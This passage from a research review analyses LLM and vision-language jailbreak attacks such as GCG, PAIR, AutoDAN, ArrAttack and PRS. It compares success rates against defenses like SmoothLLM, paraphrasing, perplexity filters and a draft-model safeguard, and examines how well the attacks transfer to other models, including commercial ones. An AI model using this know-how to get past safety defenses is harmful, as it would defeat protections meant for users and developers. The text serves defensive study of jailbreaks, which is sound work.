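| Both | 81.6% | 71.8% | 57.6% |

The modified text accounts for part of the improvement on AdvBench, but the complete attack adds about 32 percentage points beyond the text's contribution. The smoother objective gave the highest success on the source model but the worst transfer of the three versions that used an attack image. Adding the constraints lowered success on the source model by 8 points and raised transfer by 20 points on SafeBench and 28 on AdvBench, so a stronger attack on the source model can't explain the gain in transfer.

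This is the best evidence from vision-language models that requiring an image to keep working after it is altered can help it transfer to other models. It isn't conclusive, because the constraints also suppress fine detail, and the researchers did not report how often the finished images still worked on the source model after being altered. The constrained images also developed patterns resembling letters. Cui and colleagues argue that many models recognize such patterns because they learn to read text in pictures. If so, the images may transfer because of what they depict, and their robustness may be a by-product.

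In October, *Jailbreak Connectivity* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reported higher success rates on newer models. With Qwen3-VL-8B as the source model, its attack succeeded 70.0% of the time on InternVL3.5-8B and 78.6% on Gemma-3-12B. FORCE reached 66.1% and 74.6% in the same test, while the plain requests succeeded about 5% of the time. On GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the paper's attack reached 41.9% and 47.1%, compared with 17.3% and 19.7% for images that simply display harmful text.

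The test set includes legal, financial and health advice, which Cui and colleagues dropped from SafeBench because models may reasonably differ on what is harmful. Excluding these topics lowers the average success rate on GPT-5.6 only slightly, from 41.9% to 40.4%. A more serious problem is that the attack uses two small programs trained on each target model's earlier responses to predict how it will respond. Removing one program lowered success on InternVL to 54.9%, and removing the other lowered it to 39.3%. The attack's success rates therefore measure what an attacker can do after questioning the target, which is a realistic threat but not transfer in the strict sense.

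The FORCE results in that test do not have this problem. They are far higher than Lin and colleagues' results for FORCE on Llama 3.2 Vision and Qwen2.5-VL, which ranged from 2% to 28% across three sets of requests. The two papers used different source models, targets, requests and judges, so it isn't clear which difference matters. FORCE also did slightly better on Gemma than on its own source model (74.6% against 72.5%), which suggests Gemma was easy to jailbreak with images.

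### Whether flatness was the cause

None of these experiments changed flatness alone. Lin and colleagues came closest by testing the two parts of FORCE separately on Idefics3. Out of 100 requests, 53 succeeded with neither part, 55 with the part that seeks broader regions, 59 with the part that reduces reliance on fine detail, and 64 with both. The effect of seeking broader regions is too small to distinguish from chance, and even that part does more than flatten the loss.

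Cui and colleagues plotted the loss around their images and found a much smoother surface with their objective than with the standard one. But these are two different loss functions, and a smoother one can make the search easier without making the resulting image more tolerant of changes. Their results also suggest that transfer doesn't depend only on smoothness. They describe the loss surface for the standard objective with image constraints as highly irregular, yet images made that way transferred better than images made with the smoother objective and no constraints.

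Zhang and colleagues joined two jailbreak images with a continuous curve, and all 21 images sampled along it still worked. On a straight line between the same two images, only 12 of 21 worked. Successful images can therefore form connected regions, though such a region could still be narrow. Optimizing along a curve also strengthened the attack in general, but it did not specifically improve transfer. Without it, success fell by 46 points on the source model and by 42 and 44 points on the two target models.

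### What remains of the early failure

Schaeffer and colleagues claimed only that serious efforts had mostly failed to find transferable attacks, not that such attacks were impossible. That finding still looks sound for the standard attack they studied. Lin and colleagues also found that using two source models gave no consistent improvement. In the table above, their ordinary attack succeeded on at most 5 of 100 requests for Llama 3.2 Vision, Qwen2.5-VL, GPT-5 and Claude.

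The finding no longer holds for image jailbreaks in general. An image that Cui and colleagues made on a single source model raised the jailbreak success rate above the no-attack rate on all five open target models, on both SafeBench and AdvBench. On AdvBench, the gain averaged 42 points across the three targets outside the Qwen family, although part of it came from the modified text. On commercial models, the evidence for strict transfer is still limited to gains of 10 to 14 points on three small models.

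## How existing text jailbreaks respond to small changes

Several papers on text jailbreaks report both survival and transfer for the same two attack methods, GCG and PAIR. Studies of image jailbreaks rarely report both for the same method. GCG produces suffix attacks through a search guided by the source model's gradient, while PAIR uses a second language model to write semantic jailbreaks. Most of the tests date from 2023 and 2024 and used models that developers have since replaced, so the success rates are out of date, but the contrast between the two methods is still relevant to the co-occurrence claim.

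### How SmoothLLM works

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, built a perturbation defense on the observation that suffixes often stop working when a few characters change. It has four steps:

1. The system makes N copies of the prompt, typically 20 or fewer.
2. It alters a fixed percentage of the characters in each copy at random. It can insert new characters, replace scattered ones, or replace an unbroken run of them (a "patch"). It alters the whole prompt, because it doesn't know whether there is a suffix or where.
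3. The model answers every copy, and a judge program labels each answer as jailbroken or not.
4. If more than half of the answers are jailbroken, the system returns one of those. Otherwise it returns one of the others.

The vote exaggerates differences between attacks. Suppose each altered copy of a jailbreak works with probability s, independently of the others. With three copies, the attack needs at least two to work, which has probability 3s²(1 − s) + s³. With ten copies, it needs at least six, because a tie counts as a failure. The survival rates below are invented.

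| Chance that one altered copy works | Attack succeeds with 3 copies | Attack succeeds with 10 copies |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 0.6% |
| 40% | 35% | 17% |
| 60% | 65% | 63% |
| 80% | 90% | 97% |

SmoothLLM's majority vote over ten altered copies almost always stops an attack that survives 20% of alterations, but an attack that survives 80% succeeds more often against the vote than against a single alteration. A success rate against SmoothLLM is therefore closer to the share of attacks that survive more than half of their alterations than to an average survival rate.

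The original guarantee for SmoothLLM assumes that a suffix always fails once k or more of its characters change. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) relaxes this assumption by allowing the suffix to still succeed on a small fraction of the copies changed that much. The table suggests that SmoothLLM's majority vote can still block the attack as long as it succeeds on well below half of the copies.

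The defense also makes answers to ordinary questions less accurate. On PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical situations, using 20 copies with 5% patches lowered Llama 2's accuracy from 76.7% to 70.3% and that of Vicuna, another open chatbot, from 77.4% to 71.9%.

### How fragile suffixes are

Robey and colleagues made about 500 GCG suffixes on each of two models, Vicuna and Llama 2. Without a defense, the suffixes worked 98% of the time on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2. The paper reports that inserting or patching 10% of a suffix's characters cut success to below 1%.

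That figure probably overstates how fragile a single suffix is. The paper's appendix explains that the team obtained it by running SmoothLLM with two to ten copies, so it may describe the outcome of the vote. (The caption also credits the result to random replacement, not to insertion or patching.)

A separate test in the paper supports this. With two copies and 10% of the characters replaced, attacks on Vicuna still succeeded 13.9% of the time. The voting rule required both copies to work, so a single altered copy worked between 13.9% and 37% (the square root of 13.9%) of the time on average. For Llama 2, the same calculation gives 3% to 18%. Suffixes are clearly fragile, but changing a few characters doesn't always defeat them.

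Even these estimates may be somewhat high. The judge counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a jailbreak, and heavily altered prompts sometimes led the model to reply that the question made no sense.

### GCG and PAIR side by side

*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced PAIR and compared it with GCG on 100 harmful requests. Llama Guard, a language model trained to detect harmful content, classified the answers. SmoothLLM used ten copies of each prompt, with 10% of the characters altered in each copy. All the attacks in this table were made on Vicuna.

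| Test | GCG | PAIR |
|---|---|---|
| Works on Vicuna | 56% | 88% |
| Works on Vicuna behind SmoothLLM | 5% | 39% |
| Transfers to GPT-3.5 | 57% | 52% |
| Transfers to GPT-4 | 4% | 27% |
| Transfers to Gemini Pro | 4% | 25% |
| Transfers to Llama 2 | 0% | 1% |
| Transfers to Claude 2 | 0% | 0% |

The first two rows are percentages of all 100 requests. The transfer rows are percentages of only the attacks that had worked on Vicuna, so GCG's 57% on GPT-3.5 means about 32 of the 56 requests where it had succeeded. PAIR succeeded on more requests on GPT-3.5 too, about 46.

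When SmoothLLM defended Vicuna, PAIR kept 44% of its successes and GCG kept 9%. PAIR also transferred better to GPT-4 and Gemini. But GCG's result on GPT-3.5 shows that fragile attacks can transfer well. More than half of GCG's suffixes worked on GPT-3.5, although most failed on their source model when SmoothLLM defended it.

Two other tests confirm the difference in robustness. *JailbreakBench* (2024), a public collection of jailbreaks and defenses, used the same SmoothLLM settings with a different judge. On Vicuna, PAIR's success rate fell from 69% to 55% and GCG's from 80% to 4%. GCG started higher and still lost far more, so a lower initial success rate can't explain its fragility. When Robey and colleagues altered only 5% of the characters, PAIR's rate fell from 82% to 47% and GCG's from 58% to 1%.

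An attack's robustness also depends on the model it targets. In the *JailbreakBench* results, PAIR kept most of its successes on Vicuna, but its success rate on GPT-3.5 fell from 71% to 5%. The success rate of another attack, which combines a hand-written template with an optimized suffix, fell from 89% to 68% on Vicuna and from 90% to zero on Llama 2.

The same benchmark contains a readable jailbreak that is robust on one model but fails on others. The jailbreak, a popular hand-written template, worked for 90% of requests on Vicuna and for 73% when SmoothLLM defended the model. It worked for none on Llama 2, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. *JailbreakBench* suggests that OpenAI had probably blocked this template because it was so well known. That would explain the GPT results but not the result on Llama 2, where nearly all PAIR and GCG attacks also failed.

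Comparing PAIR prompts only with each other avoids mixing two kinds of jailbreak. Prompts made on GPT-4 transferred better than those made on Vicuna, succeeding 65% of the time on GPT-3.5 compared with 52%, and 44% on Gemini compared with 25%. In Chao and colleagues' test, PAIR also kept slightly more of its successes under the SmoothLLM defense on GPT-4 (52%) than on Vicuna (44%), but in *JailbreakBench* it kept fewer on GPT-4 (56%) than on Vicuna (80%). A simpler explanation for the better transfer is that GPT-4 was harder to jailbreak, so the prompts that succeeded there were stronger.

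### Rewriting the prompt instead of scrambling it

Readable jailbreaks could survive random typos better just because language models handle typos well. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (Ji, Hou and colleagues, 2024) tests a defense that also makes copies of the prompt and takes a vote, but uses a language model to rewrite each copy while trying to preserve its meaning. The model might summarize the prompt, paraphrase it or correct its spelling. In the full version, a small trained network chooses which rewrites to use for each prompt.

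The table shows success rates on Vicuna for 50 harmful requests. AutoDAN automatically refines hand-written jailbreaks, so its prompts are readable.

| Defense | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| SmoothLLM, random replacement | 0% | 46% | 56% |
| Spelling correction | 14% | 52% | 50% |
| Paraphrase | 12% | 40% | 52% |
| Summary | 4% | 28% | 28% |
| Trained choice of rewrites | 2% | 20% | 26% |

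The paper calls these "transfer attacks" because prompts made for an undefended model are tested on a defended copy of the same model. These tests measure whether the attacks still work against the defense, not whether they transfer between different models.

Suffixes did worst under every defense, including rewrites designed to keep a prompt's meaning, so typos are not the only changes that break them. Readable prompts were also not always robust. On Llama 2, summarizing the prompt cut AutoDAN's success rate from 76% to zero and PAIR's from 86% to 28%.

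Spelling correction cut PAIR's success on Vicuna by almost half, although Ji and colleagues expected it to do little because PAIR's prompts rarely contain mistakes. If most prompts hardly changed, something other than the spelling fixes must have caused much of the drop. Vicuna may answer the same prompt differently on different tries, or the model doing the rewriting may have softened the request. Running the vote on unaltered copies would help to show how much of the drop comes from the rewriting.

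The full version of the defense reduced the quality of ordinary answers much less than SmoothLLM did. On AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge model prefers a chatbot's answers to those of an older model, Vicuna scored 86.9% without a defense, 84.4% with the trained choice of rewrites and 58.7% with SmoothLLM's random replacement.

### The dispute over universal suffixes

Zou and colleagues introduced GCG in 2023 and reported that suffixes made on small open models also worked on commercial chatbots. About two months later, Robey and colleagues tried to reproduce part of this result with suffixes made on Vicuna. The suffixes worked 28.7% of the time on GPT-3.5, close to the original 34.3%, but only 5.6% of the time on GPT-4, compared with 34.5% originally. Robey and colleagues suspected that OpenAI had patched GPT-4, but a patch can't explain why they also found no transfer between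 Vicuna and Llama 2.

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, ran a broader test on 13 open models. They made three suffixes on each of three sets of source models from the original work, and measured how much each suffix raised the success rate above that of the plain request. They tested the suffixes on the same 25 requests used to make them, which should have helped the attacks.

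Six of the 13 models had learned from comparisons between better and worse answers (preference training). On all six, the average gain was close to zero for every set of source models. Suffixes did transfer to some models that had learned to refuse only by imitating example answers, such as Koala-7B and, in some cases, MPT-7B.

Making the suffixes on preference-trained models didn't help. Suffixes made on the smaller Llama 2 failed on the larger one, and vice versa. Between the two Gemma models, the average gain in attack success was 13.3 points in one direction and zero in the other. Between two versions of Starling, it was 48 points in one direction and zero in the other. Some of these failures reflect weak attacks. Suffixes made on the larger Llama 2 raised success on that model by only 4 points, so they had almost no effect to transfer.

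Meade and colleagues also repeated part of the original experiment with the original settings and got similar success rates on four models, but three of the four were source models, so only the MPT-7B result measured transfer. They conclude that the disagreement comes from the range of models tested, not from faulty data in the earlier work. This seems right for the open models, so the original results did not justify the general belief that suffixes transfer.

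*Snare* (2026) also found uneven transfer when it compared models from three families with versions adapted by LoRA, a form of further training that adds a small number of parameters. Suffix transfer between a model and its adapted version dropped sharply, even though the two share an architecture and most of their parameters.

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) studies prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email. An attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the attacker's action, which avoids the problem of lenient judges. GCG attacks succeeded 24.1% of the time on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, but attacks made on small open models did not transfer to GPT-5.

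GPT-5 was hard to attack by any method in that study. TAP, which extends PAIR and writes readable prompts, succeeded in only about 5% of attempts even when it attacked GPT-5 directly. GCG's failure to transfer may therefore reflect GPT-5's strength as well as the attacks' weakness. Prompt injection also differs from jailbreaking because developers may not have trained the agent to refuse the action the attacker wants.

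*AnchorRep* (2026) reused 15 suffixes on requests they were not made for. Poorly optimized suffixes worked 71.3% of the time, compared with 46.3% for well-optimized ones. This test measured universality rather than transfer between models, and the sample is small, but the result suggests that harder optimization can make a suffix more specific to its original request. None of these 2026 figures measures how often a suffix still works after a character is changed.

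### Does readability explain both?

Chao and colleagues think PAIR transfers better largely because its prompts are meaningful. Developers train language models on similar data, so a persuasive framing may exploit a weakness that many models share. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks* (2025) also attributes PAIR's transfer to its readable prompts.

A prompt's meaning could explain its robustness just as well. Ordinary language is redundant, so a model can still understand a story with several misspelled words. An optimized string may depend on exactly how the model splits it into tokens, and changing one character can alter that split. Readable prompts would then survive more changes and transfer more often, but neither property would cause the other.

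The evidence for this explanation is mixed. Meade and colleagues found that AutoDAN's readable prompts also transferred inconsistently and did especially poorly on preference-trained models, so readability alone isn't enough to make a prompt transfer reliably.

Suffixes also carry more meaning than they appear to. Ji and colleagues had Vicuna paraphrase 100 GCG prompts, and 83 of the paraphrases contained a familiar framing, such as role play. People who saw a model's answer and two paraphrases picked the matching one 74% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Yet GCG attacks succeeded only 12% of the time when the defense paraphrased them. The meaning that a paraphrase recovers is evidently either not what makes most suffixes work or too weak to work alone.

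To separate the explanations, researchers would have to compare robust and fragile attacks within each kind of jailbreak. They could take large sets of existing suffixes and readable prompts, all made on one source model for the same requests. They would run each attack many times unaltered, then many times with random typos and with rewrites, and record its survival rate. They would then try every original attack on several target models that weren't used to make or select the attacks.

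The comparison should match attacks on their success rate before perturbation, because a stronger attack may both survive perturbation better and transfer better. It should also match them on length, since changing 10% of a long prompt differs from changing 10% of a short one. If readability explains the pattern, robust attacks should transfer no better than fragile ones among suffixes or among readable prompts. They should still transfer better within each group if robustness itself helps transfer or reflects something else that does.

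The main practical difficulty is finding enough robust suffixes. A study would need about 135 robust suffixes and 135 fragile ones to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between transfer rates of 20% and 35% at the 5% significance level. In Chao and colleagues' test on Vicuna, GCG succeeded on 56 requests without a defense and on 5 with SmoothLLM. At that rate, researchers would need about 1,500 working suffixes to find 135 robust ones. They would need fewer if they measured how often each suffix survives perturbation instead of sorting suffixes into two groups.

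None of the studies in this section tested whether the individual jailbreaks that survive perturbation also transfer across models. Chao and colleagues and *JailbreakBench* report averages for whole attack methods, Ji and colleagues measured survival but not transfer, and Meade and colleagues did the reverse.

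## Attacks made under pressure from a defense

In most of the previous section's tests, researchers made jailbreaks on an undefended model and added the defense afterwards. The defense claim is about attackers who respond to a defense. An ideal test of it would compare equally equipped attackers, some facing a defense and some not. Several published studies each cover part of that test.

### What a defense selects for

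*Guiding not Forcing* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the jailbreaks that work on a source model as a region that partly overlaps with the region that works on a target model. An extra requirement, such as getting past a defense, shrinks the usable part of the source region. The effect on transfer depends on whether the requirement removes a larger share of the overlap or of the rest.

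As an invented example, suppose a search finds 1,000 jailbreaks for an undefended model, and 200 of them also work on a target model. If a defense lets through half of the 200 that transfer and a tenth of the 800 that don't, 180 remain and 100 of them transfer, so the transfer rate rises from 20% to about 56%. If it instead lets through a tenth of the 200 and half of the 800, 420 remain and only 20 transfer, so the rate falls to about 5%.

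Even in the first case, the same amount of searching now finds 100 transferable jailbreaks instead of 200. But many attackers need only one jailbreak. If they keep searching until one gets past the defense, they search about 5.6 times as long, and the jailbreak they find has a 56% chance of transferring instead of 20%. The danger to other models therefore depends on which attacks the defense lets through and how many attackers are willing to search that much longer.

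### Prompts selected to survive SmoothLLM

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Model Transfer to All*, tested ArrAttack, an attack that favors readable prompts likely to survive SmoothLLM's random character changes. They compared versions of the attack with and without this selection to measure its effect. The table averages results for Llama 2, Vicuna and Guanaco, with 196 harmful requests per model. Two of the three other defenses add protective text to the prompt, and the third paraphrases it.

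| Version | No defense | SmoothLLM | Three other defenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic attack | 96.4% | 24.1% | 33.7% |
| Basic attack with selection | 92.5% | 49.5% | 52.7% |
| Full ArrAttack | 97.1% | 59.2% | 58.4% |

Selection raised success in all 12 combinations of model and defense, although it used data only from SmoothLLM on Llama 2. Readable jailbreaks that survive one kind of change therefore seem to survive others too, which was not always true of the images that Arnab and colleagues tested. Selection slightly lowered success without a defense, so a higher initial success rate can't explain the gain. The selected prompts could still be stronger individually, because these rates count a request as a success if any of many attempts works.

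The size of the effect depends on which model judges the answers. The figures above come from a small classifier. When GPT-4 judged the answers, the full attack's success rate against SmoothLLM on Llama 2 fell from 33.7% to 10.2%. Across six defenses on three models, its average lead over the best competing attack shrank from 24 percentage points to 10.

Li and colleagues then took 50 prompts that had worked on Llama 2 from each of four attacks and tried them on three other models. ReNeLLM and AutoDAN-HGA (a version of AutoDAN) produce readable prompts, while AmpleGCG produces suffixes.

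| Attack | Llama 2 | Llama 2 behind SmoothLLM | Vicuna-13B | GPT-4 | Claude 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArrAttack | 93.9% | 33.7% | 84% | 74% | 40% |
| ReNeLLM | 51.0% | 5.1% | 76% | 74% | 8% |
| AutoDAN-HGA | 27.6% | 6.6% | 78% | 66% | 0% |
| AmpleGCG | 88.3% | 0.0% | 6% | 0% | 0% |

The first two columns are percentages of all 196 requests, and the last three are percentages of the 50 prompts.

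ArrAttack did best against SmoothLLM and was first or tied for first on every target, while AmpleGCG was last throughout, which fits the idea that robustness brings transfer. But ReNeLLM rarely got past SmoothLLM on Llama 2 and still matched ArrAttack on GPT-4. Li and colleagues think this is because ReNeLLM uses a GPT model to write and judge its prompts. AutoDAN-HGA also had help from GPT-4. If that help explains their success, the GPT-4 results are weak evidence for or against a link between robustness and transfer. On Vicuna-13B, the three readable attacks succeeded with 42, 39 and 38 prompts out of 50, differences that could easily be due to chance.

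ArrAttack clearly beats the other readable attacks only on Claude 3, where it succeeded 20 times and they succeeded 4 and 0 times. Even there, the cause is uncertain, because ArrAttack differs from the other attacks in much more than its selection for robustness. Comparing the versions in the first two rows of the earlier table would isolate the effect of selection, but the paper reports only their results against defenses, not on GPT-4 or Claude 3.

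Selection may also favor stronger prompts, and Angell and colleagues found that a jailbreak's strength on its source model helps predict whether it transfers. AmpleGCG's fragility and failure to transfer are also inconclusive, since readability could explain both.

Another possibility is that rewriting makes the requests less harmful. In one of the paper's examples, the original request is for instructions, while the rewritten one is about how criminals operate. Other models might answer the rewritten request just because it is milder, whether or not they have a defense. The transfer results come from the more lenient judge, which would be more likely to count such an answer as a success.

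The study's data could support a much better test. For each of 49,125 jailbreaks that worked on Llama 2, Li and colleagues recorded how many of 20 altered copies still worked. These jailbreaks came from one method and only 150 requests, so researchers could compare robust and fragile prompts for the same request. Trying a sample of them on other models would directly test whether jailbreaks that survive perturbation also tend to transfer, provided the judge checked every answer against the original request.

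### Fluency filters

A fluency filter blocks prompts that don't resemble natural text. It usually measures perplexity, which is how unpredictable a text is to a language model. The filter doesn't change the prompt, so a fluent jailbreak can pass it and still fail if one letter changes. Studies of fluency filters therefore show how attackers respond to a defense, but not whether making a jailbreak robust to perturbation improves its transfer to other models.

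*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) found that early filters caught every machine-optimized prompt tested but also flagged about one in ten ordinary prompts. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* found that a filter and SmoothLLM both reduced PAIR's success much less than GCG's. In that comparison, the attacker made the prompts on an undefended model.

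In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025) tested attacks adapted to a filter. The filter counts how often each pair of neighboring tokens appears in a very large collection of text, and is set to pass 99.9% of normal text. The table shows average success on ten open models and 300 harmful requests. The PRS attack combines a hand-written template with a suffix found by random search.

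| Attack | No filter | Filter added afterwards | Attack adapted to the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 28% | 1% | 24% |
| PRS | 89% | 0% | 82% |
| AutoDAN | 22% | 16% | 19% |
| PAIR | 13% | 13% | 13% |

(The paper prints an average of 9% for GCG with the filter added afterwards, but its ten individual results average 0.9%.)

The filter blocked nearly all GCG and PRS attacks until the attackers adapted them, after which both methods recovered most of their success. The adapted PRS suffixes for Llama 2 were about 14 times less surprising to that model than the originals, but they still read as jumbled words. In this case, the defense did not push attackers from suffixes to semantic jailbreaks.

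In a test with 50 requests on Llama 2, having to adapt to the filter lowered PRS's success rate from 90% to 62% and raised the median computation by about half. With a filter based on Llama 2's own perplexity, the success rate was also 62%, but the computation rose to nearly seven times the unfiltered amount.

A stricter setting, which blocks 5% of normal text, kept PRS to about 25%. But even the lenient setting blocked 29% of the harmful requests in German and 69% in Finnish, compared with 0.3% of the same requests in English, which suggests that it would block many harmless prompts in German and Finnish too.

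The same paper includes a test close to the ideal one. Boreiko and colleagues made GCG and PRS attacks on Llama 2 with the filter set to different levels of strictness, then tried them on several GPT models and large open models. As the filter became stricter, success on Llama 2 fell, but transfer to most of the other models stayed high. They suggest that adapted attacks may discover features that generalize well.

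This result suggests that a filter can protect the model behind it without making the resulting attacks any less dangerous to models that don't have one. That is relevant to the defense claim, but it doesn't show that the filter increases danger. Transfer stayed high while success on the source model fell, but danger would increase only if the filter raised the number of attacks that work on other models.

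The hand-written template may also explain part of PRS's transfer. The template stays largely the same at every level of strictness, so it could keep working on other models regardless of the suffix. This explanation doesn't apply to GCG, which has no template.

*AutoDAN* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports a more favorable result for fluency. (This is a different method from the AutoDAN in the tables above.) Its readable prompts transferred to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 better than GCG's suffixes when the attacker used a single source model or only a few example requests. The method also searches differently from GCG, so the readability requirement may not be the reason for the better transfer.

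### When extra demands reduce transfer

Yang and colleagues studied requirements that attackers impose on themselves beyond getting a harmful answer. The usual objective for a suffix attack also rewards the source model for starting its answer with fixed wording. The researchers found it unnecessary to require that the model use an opening it would not naturally choose, or that it match the later words of that opening exactly. They made attacks on Llama 3 8B with each combination of these two requirements and tried them on seven other models. The rates are percentages of 200 harmful requests, averaged over three runs.

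| Demands kept | Success on source model | Average success on targets |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 31.5% | 18.4% |
| Unnatural opening only | 25.8% | 14.1% |
| Exact later wording only | 51.0% | 44.8% |
| Neither | 85.2% | 50.3% |

Removing both demands raised average transfer from 18.4% to 50.3%. Transfer rose from 17.8% to 88.2% on Vicuna but only from 5.8% to 13.5% on GPT-4. With Llama 2 as the source model, the average rose from 20.5% to 49.9%.

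Much of this could be due to stronger attacks, since success on the source model rose almost in proportion to transfer. Average transfer was 58% of source success with both demands and 59% with neither. The third row suggests that strength isn't the only cause. Dropping only the unnatural opening raised source success by 20 points and transfer by 26. Dropping the exact wording as well raised source success by another 34 points but transfer by only 6. However, source success in the third row varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 25 points.

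These constraints apply to the model's answer, while a perturbation defense constrains the prompt, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about defenses. It does show that adding constraints to an attack doesn't necessarily make it transfer better. In this experiment, added constraints lowered both success on the source model and transfer, whereas in Cui and colleagues' image experiments they lowered success on the source model but improved transfer. Yang and colleagues note that a perplexity filter can still detect the more transferable prompts, so those prompts were not fluent.

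### What different attacks cost

If a defense makes one kind of attack need more computation, attackers may switch to another, so it matters how much computation each attack needed before the defense. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, measured the computation that three attacks needed on 200 harmful requests, with at most ten steps per request. The table shows the average computation per request, in trillions of arithmetic operations, at the point where an attack had succeeded on half of the requests. The template attack picks from a set of well-known jailbreak formats.

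| Target model | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 20.0 | 15.5 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 399.7 | 38.9 | 22.8 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | not reached | 31.3 | 21.2 |
| The same Qwen3 with extra safety training | 189.0 | 44.8 | 24.5 |

On the larger Qwen2.5 model, GCG needed about ten times as much computation as PAIR and 18 times as much as templates. This weakens one version of the defense claim. If readable jailbreaks already take less computation, an attacker trying to save computation has little reason to use suffixes, so a defense that stops suffixes changes that attacker's behavior very little.

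However, the ranking of attacks by computation depends on the setting. Boreiko and colleagues found that PRS beat PAIR on both success and computation, even after adapting to the filter. Their models ran with a safety-focused system prompt, and PAIR succeeded on only 4% of requests on Llama 2. Neither study counts the human effort that went into ready-made templates, so both understate the effort behind template-based attacks.

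A defense can also favor suffix attacks. Extra safety training on Qwen3 lowered PAIR's success rate after ten steps from 98% to 75%, but raised GCG's from 36% to 67%. Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which included attacks in natural language but not the strings that GCG finds. PAIR still required far fewer resources on this model, so most attackers would still have had reason to prefer it. If a defense pushes attackers toward suffixes, though, it might reduce transfer, since suffixes have usually transferred less reliably to well-defended models.

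An attacker can save computation by searching for a jailbreak on a small model and transferring it to a larger one. Suffixes that Ehghaghi and colleagues made on the smallest Qwen2.5 model worked 99% of the time on that model and 15% of the time on Qwen3-8B. More searching on the small model raised success on the larger one quickly at first, then helped little. The study didn't test attacks adapted to defenses, so it doesn't show how much more computation an attacker would need against a perturbation defense.

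### Catching transferable jailbreaks with a small model

Defenders can use transfer too. If a jailbreak works on many models, it may also work on a tiny, cheap one, and the defender can try it there first. Cai and colleagues built a safeguard on this idea:

1. A small "draft" model writes 20 answers to the incoming prompt.
2. The harmful-content detector Llama Guard 2 checks each answer together with the prompt.
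3. If more than 15% of the answers are unsafe, which means at least four of the 20, the system refuses the prompt. Otherwise it passes the prompt to the large model.

The user never sees the draft answers, so their quality hardly matters. The two draft models have 125 million and 135 million parameters, while the largest model they protected has 72 billion.

The safeguard can catch a jailbreak even if it doesn't transfer reliably. If each draft answer has a 20% chance of being unsafe, independently of the others, the safeguard catches the jailbreak 59% of the time. The catch rate rises to 89% if that chance is 30% and falls to 13% if it is 10%. These figures are a rough guide, because draft answers to the same prompt are probably not independent. Harmless prompts almost never produced unsafe drafts.

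With the better draft model, the safeguard missed 32% fewer attacks on average than Llama Guard 2 checking only the prompt. It also missed 17% fewer than Llama Guard 2 checking the large model's finished answer, although this varied greatly between attacks and models. The safeguard took 0.4 to 1.4 seconds per check, while checks that had to wait for a full answer took more than five minutes in the slowest case. It accepted 98% of ordinary prompts, the same as Llama Guard 2 on prompts alone, while a perplexity filter accepted 88%.

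The average combines very different results for different attacks. Compared with checking only the prompt, the safeguard reduced missed attacks by 57% for GCG but by only 7.7% for AutoDAN. GCG suffixes transferred to the small models up to 88% of the time, whereas most transfer rates for AutoDAN were below 20%. Readable prompts like AutoDAN's usually transfer better than GCG suffixes, but they may have done worse here because the smallest models can't follow AutoDAN's long scenarios. A model this small may also answer a harmful request even without an attack, because it has little safety training.

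This is disappointing for a defender who already uses SmoothLLM, because the draft model helps most against suffixes, which SmoothLLM already stops well, and least against the readable prompts that more often get through. A larger draft model might understand those prompts better, but it would take more compute to run and might refuse some of the jailbreaks that it must answer for the safeguard to work.

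Cai and colleagues discuss adaptive attacks but do not test any. They argue that an attacker would struggle to optimize one prompt against two models that split text into tokens differently. This is a real obstacle for gradient-based attacks such as GCG, but much less of one for PAIR, which uses only the models' answers. An attacker using PAIR could try prompts on a copy of the draft model.

An attack adapted to this safeguard would have to work on the large model and fail on the small one. In the invented example, the safeguard removes more of the overlap than of the rest, so it should discourage transferable jailbreaks. But it only discourages transfer to small models. A jailbreak that depends on a long story or a complicated instruction could pass because the draft model doesn't understand it, and then work on every large model that can understand it.

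## Statistical studies of what predicts transfer between language models

The draft-model safeguard works because some jailbreaks transfer to a small model and others don't. Several teams have looked for measurable properties that distinguish the two groups. If one of these properties also helps a jailbreak survive perturbation, robust jailbreaks could transfer more often even if robustness itself doesn't help them transfer.

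### The refusal direction

A language model processes a prompt in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction among these activations largely controls refusal. Adding it to the activations makes a model refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it makes the model refuse fewer harmful ones. The refusal direction v at a given layer is

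v = (average activation on harmful prompts) − (average activation on harmless prompts)

Both averages use the activation at the last token of each prompt. Ball and colleagues used the layer where this direction has the most influence on the model's behavior. They then defined three quantities for a request with activation a, whose activation becomes a′ when a suffix follows it:

- Refusal alignment is a · v, which is large if the request on its own strongly activates the refusal direction.
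- Suffix push is a · v − a′ · v, or how far the suffix moves the activation away from refusal.
- Sideways shift is the length of the part of a′ − a that is perpendicular to v.

For example, suppose activations had only two numbers and v were (1, 0). If a suffix moved the activation from (5, 1) to (2, 3), the push would be 3 and the sideways shift 2.

### Tests across requests

Ball and colleagues studied Qwen 2.5 3B, Vicuna 13B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.2 1B. On each model, they ran GCG 100 times for each of 100 harmful requests, with a different random seed each time, which produced 10,000 suffixes per model. A larger language model judged the answers, and a person who checked 2,000 of its labels agreed with 98.65% of them.

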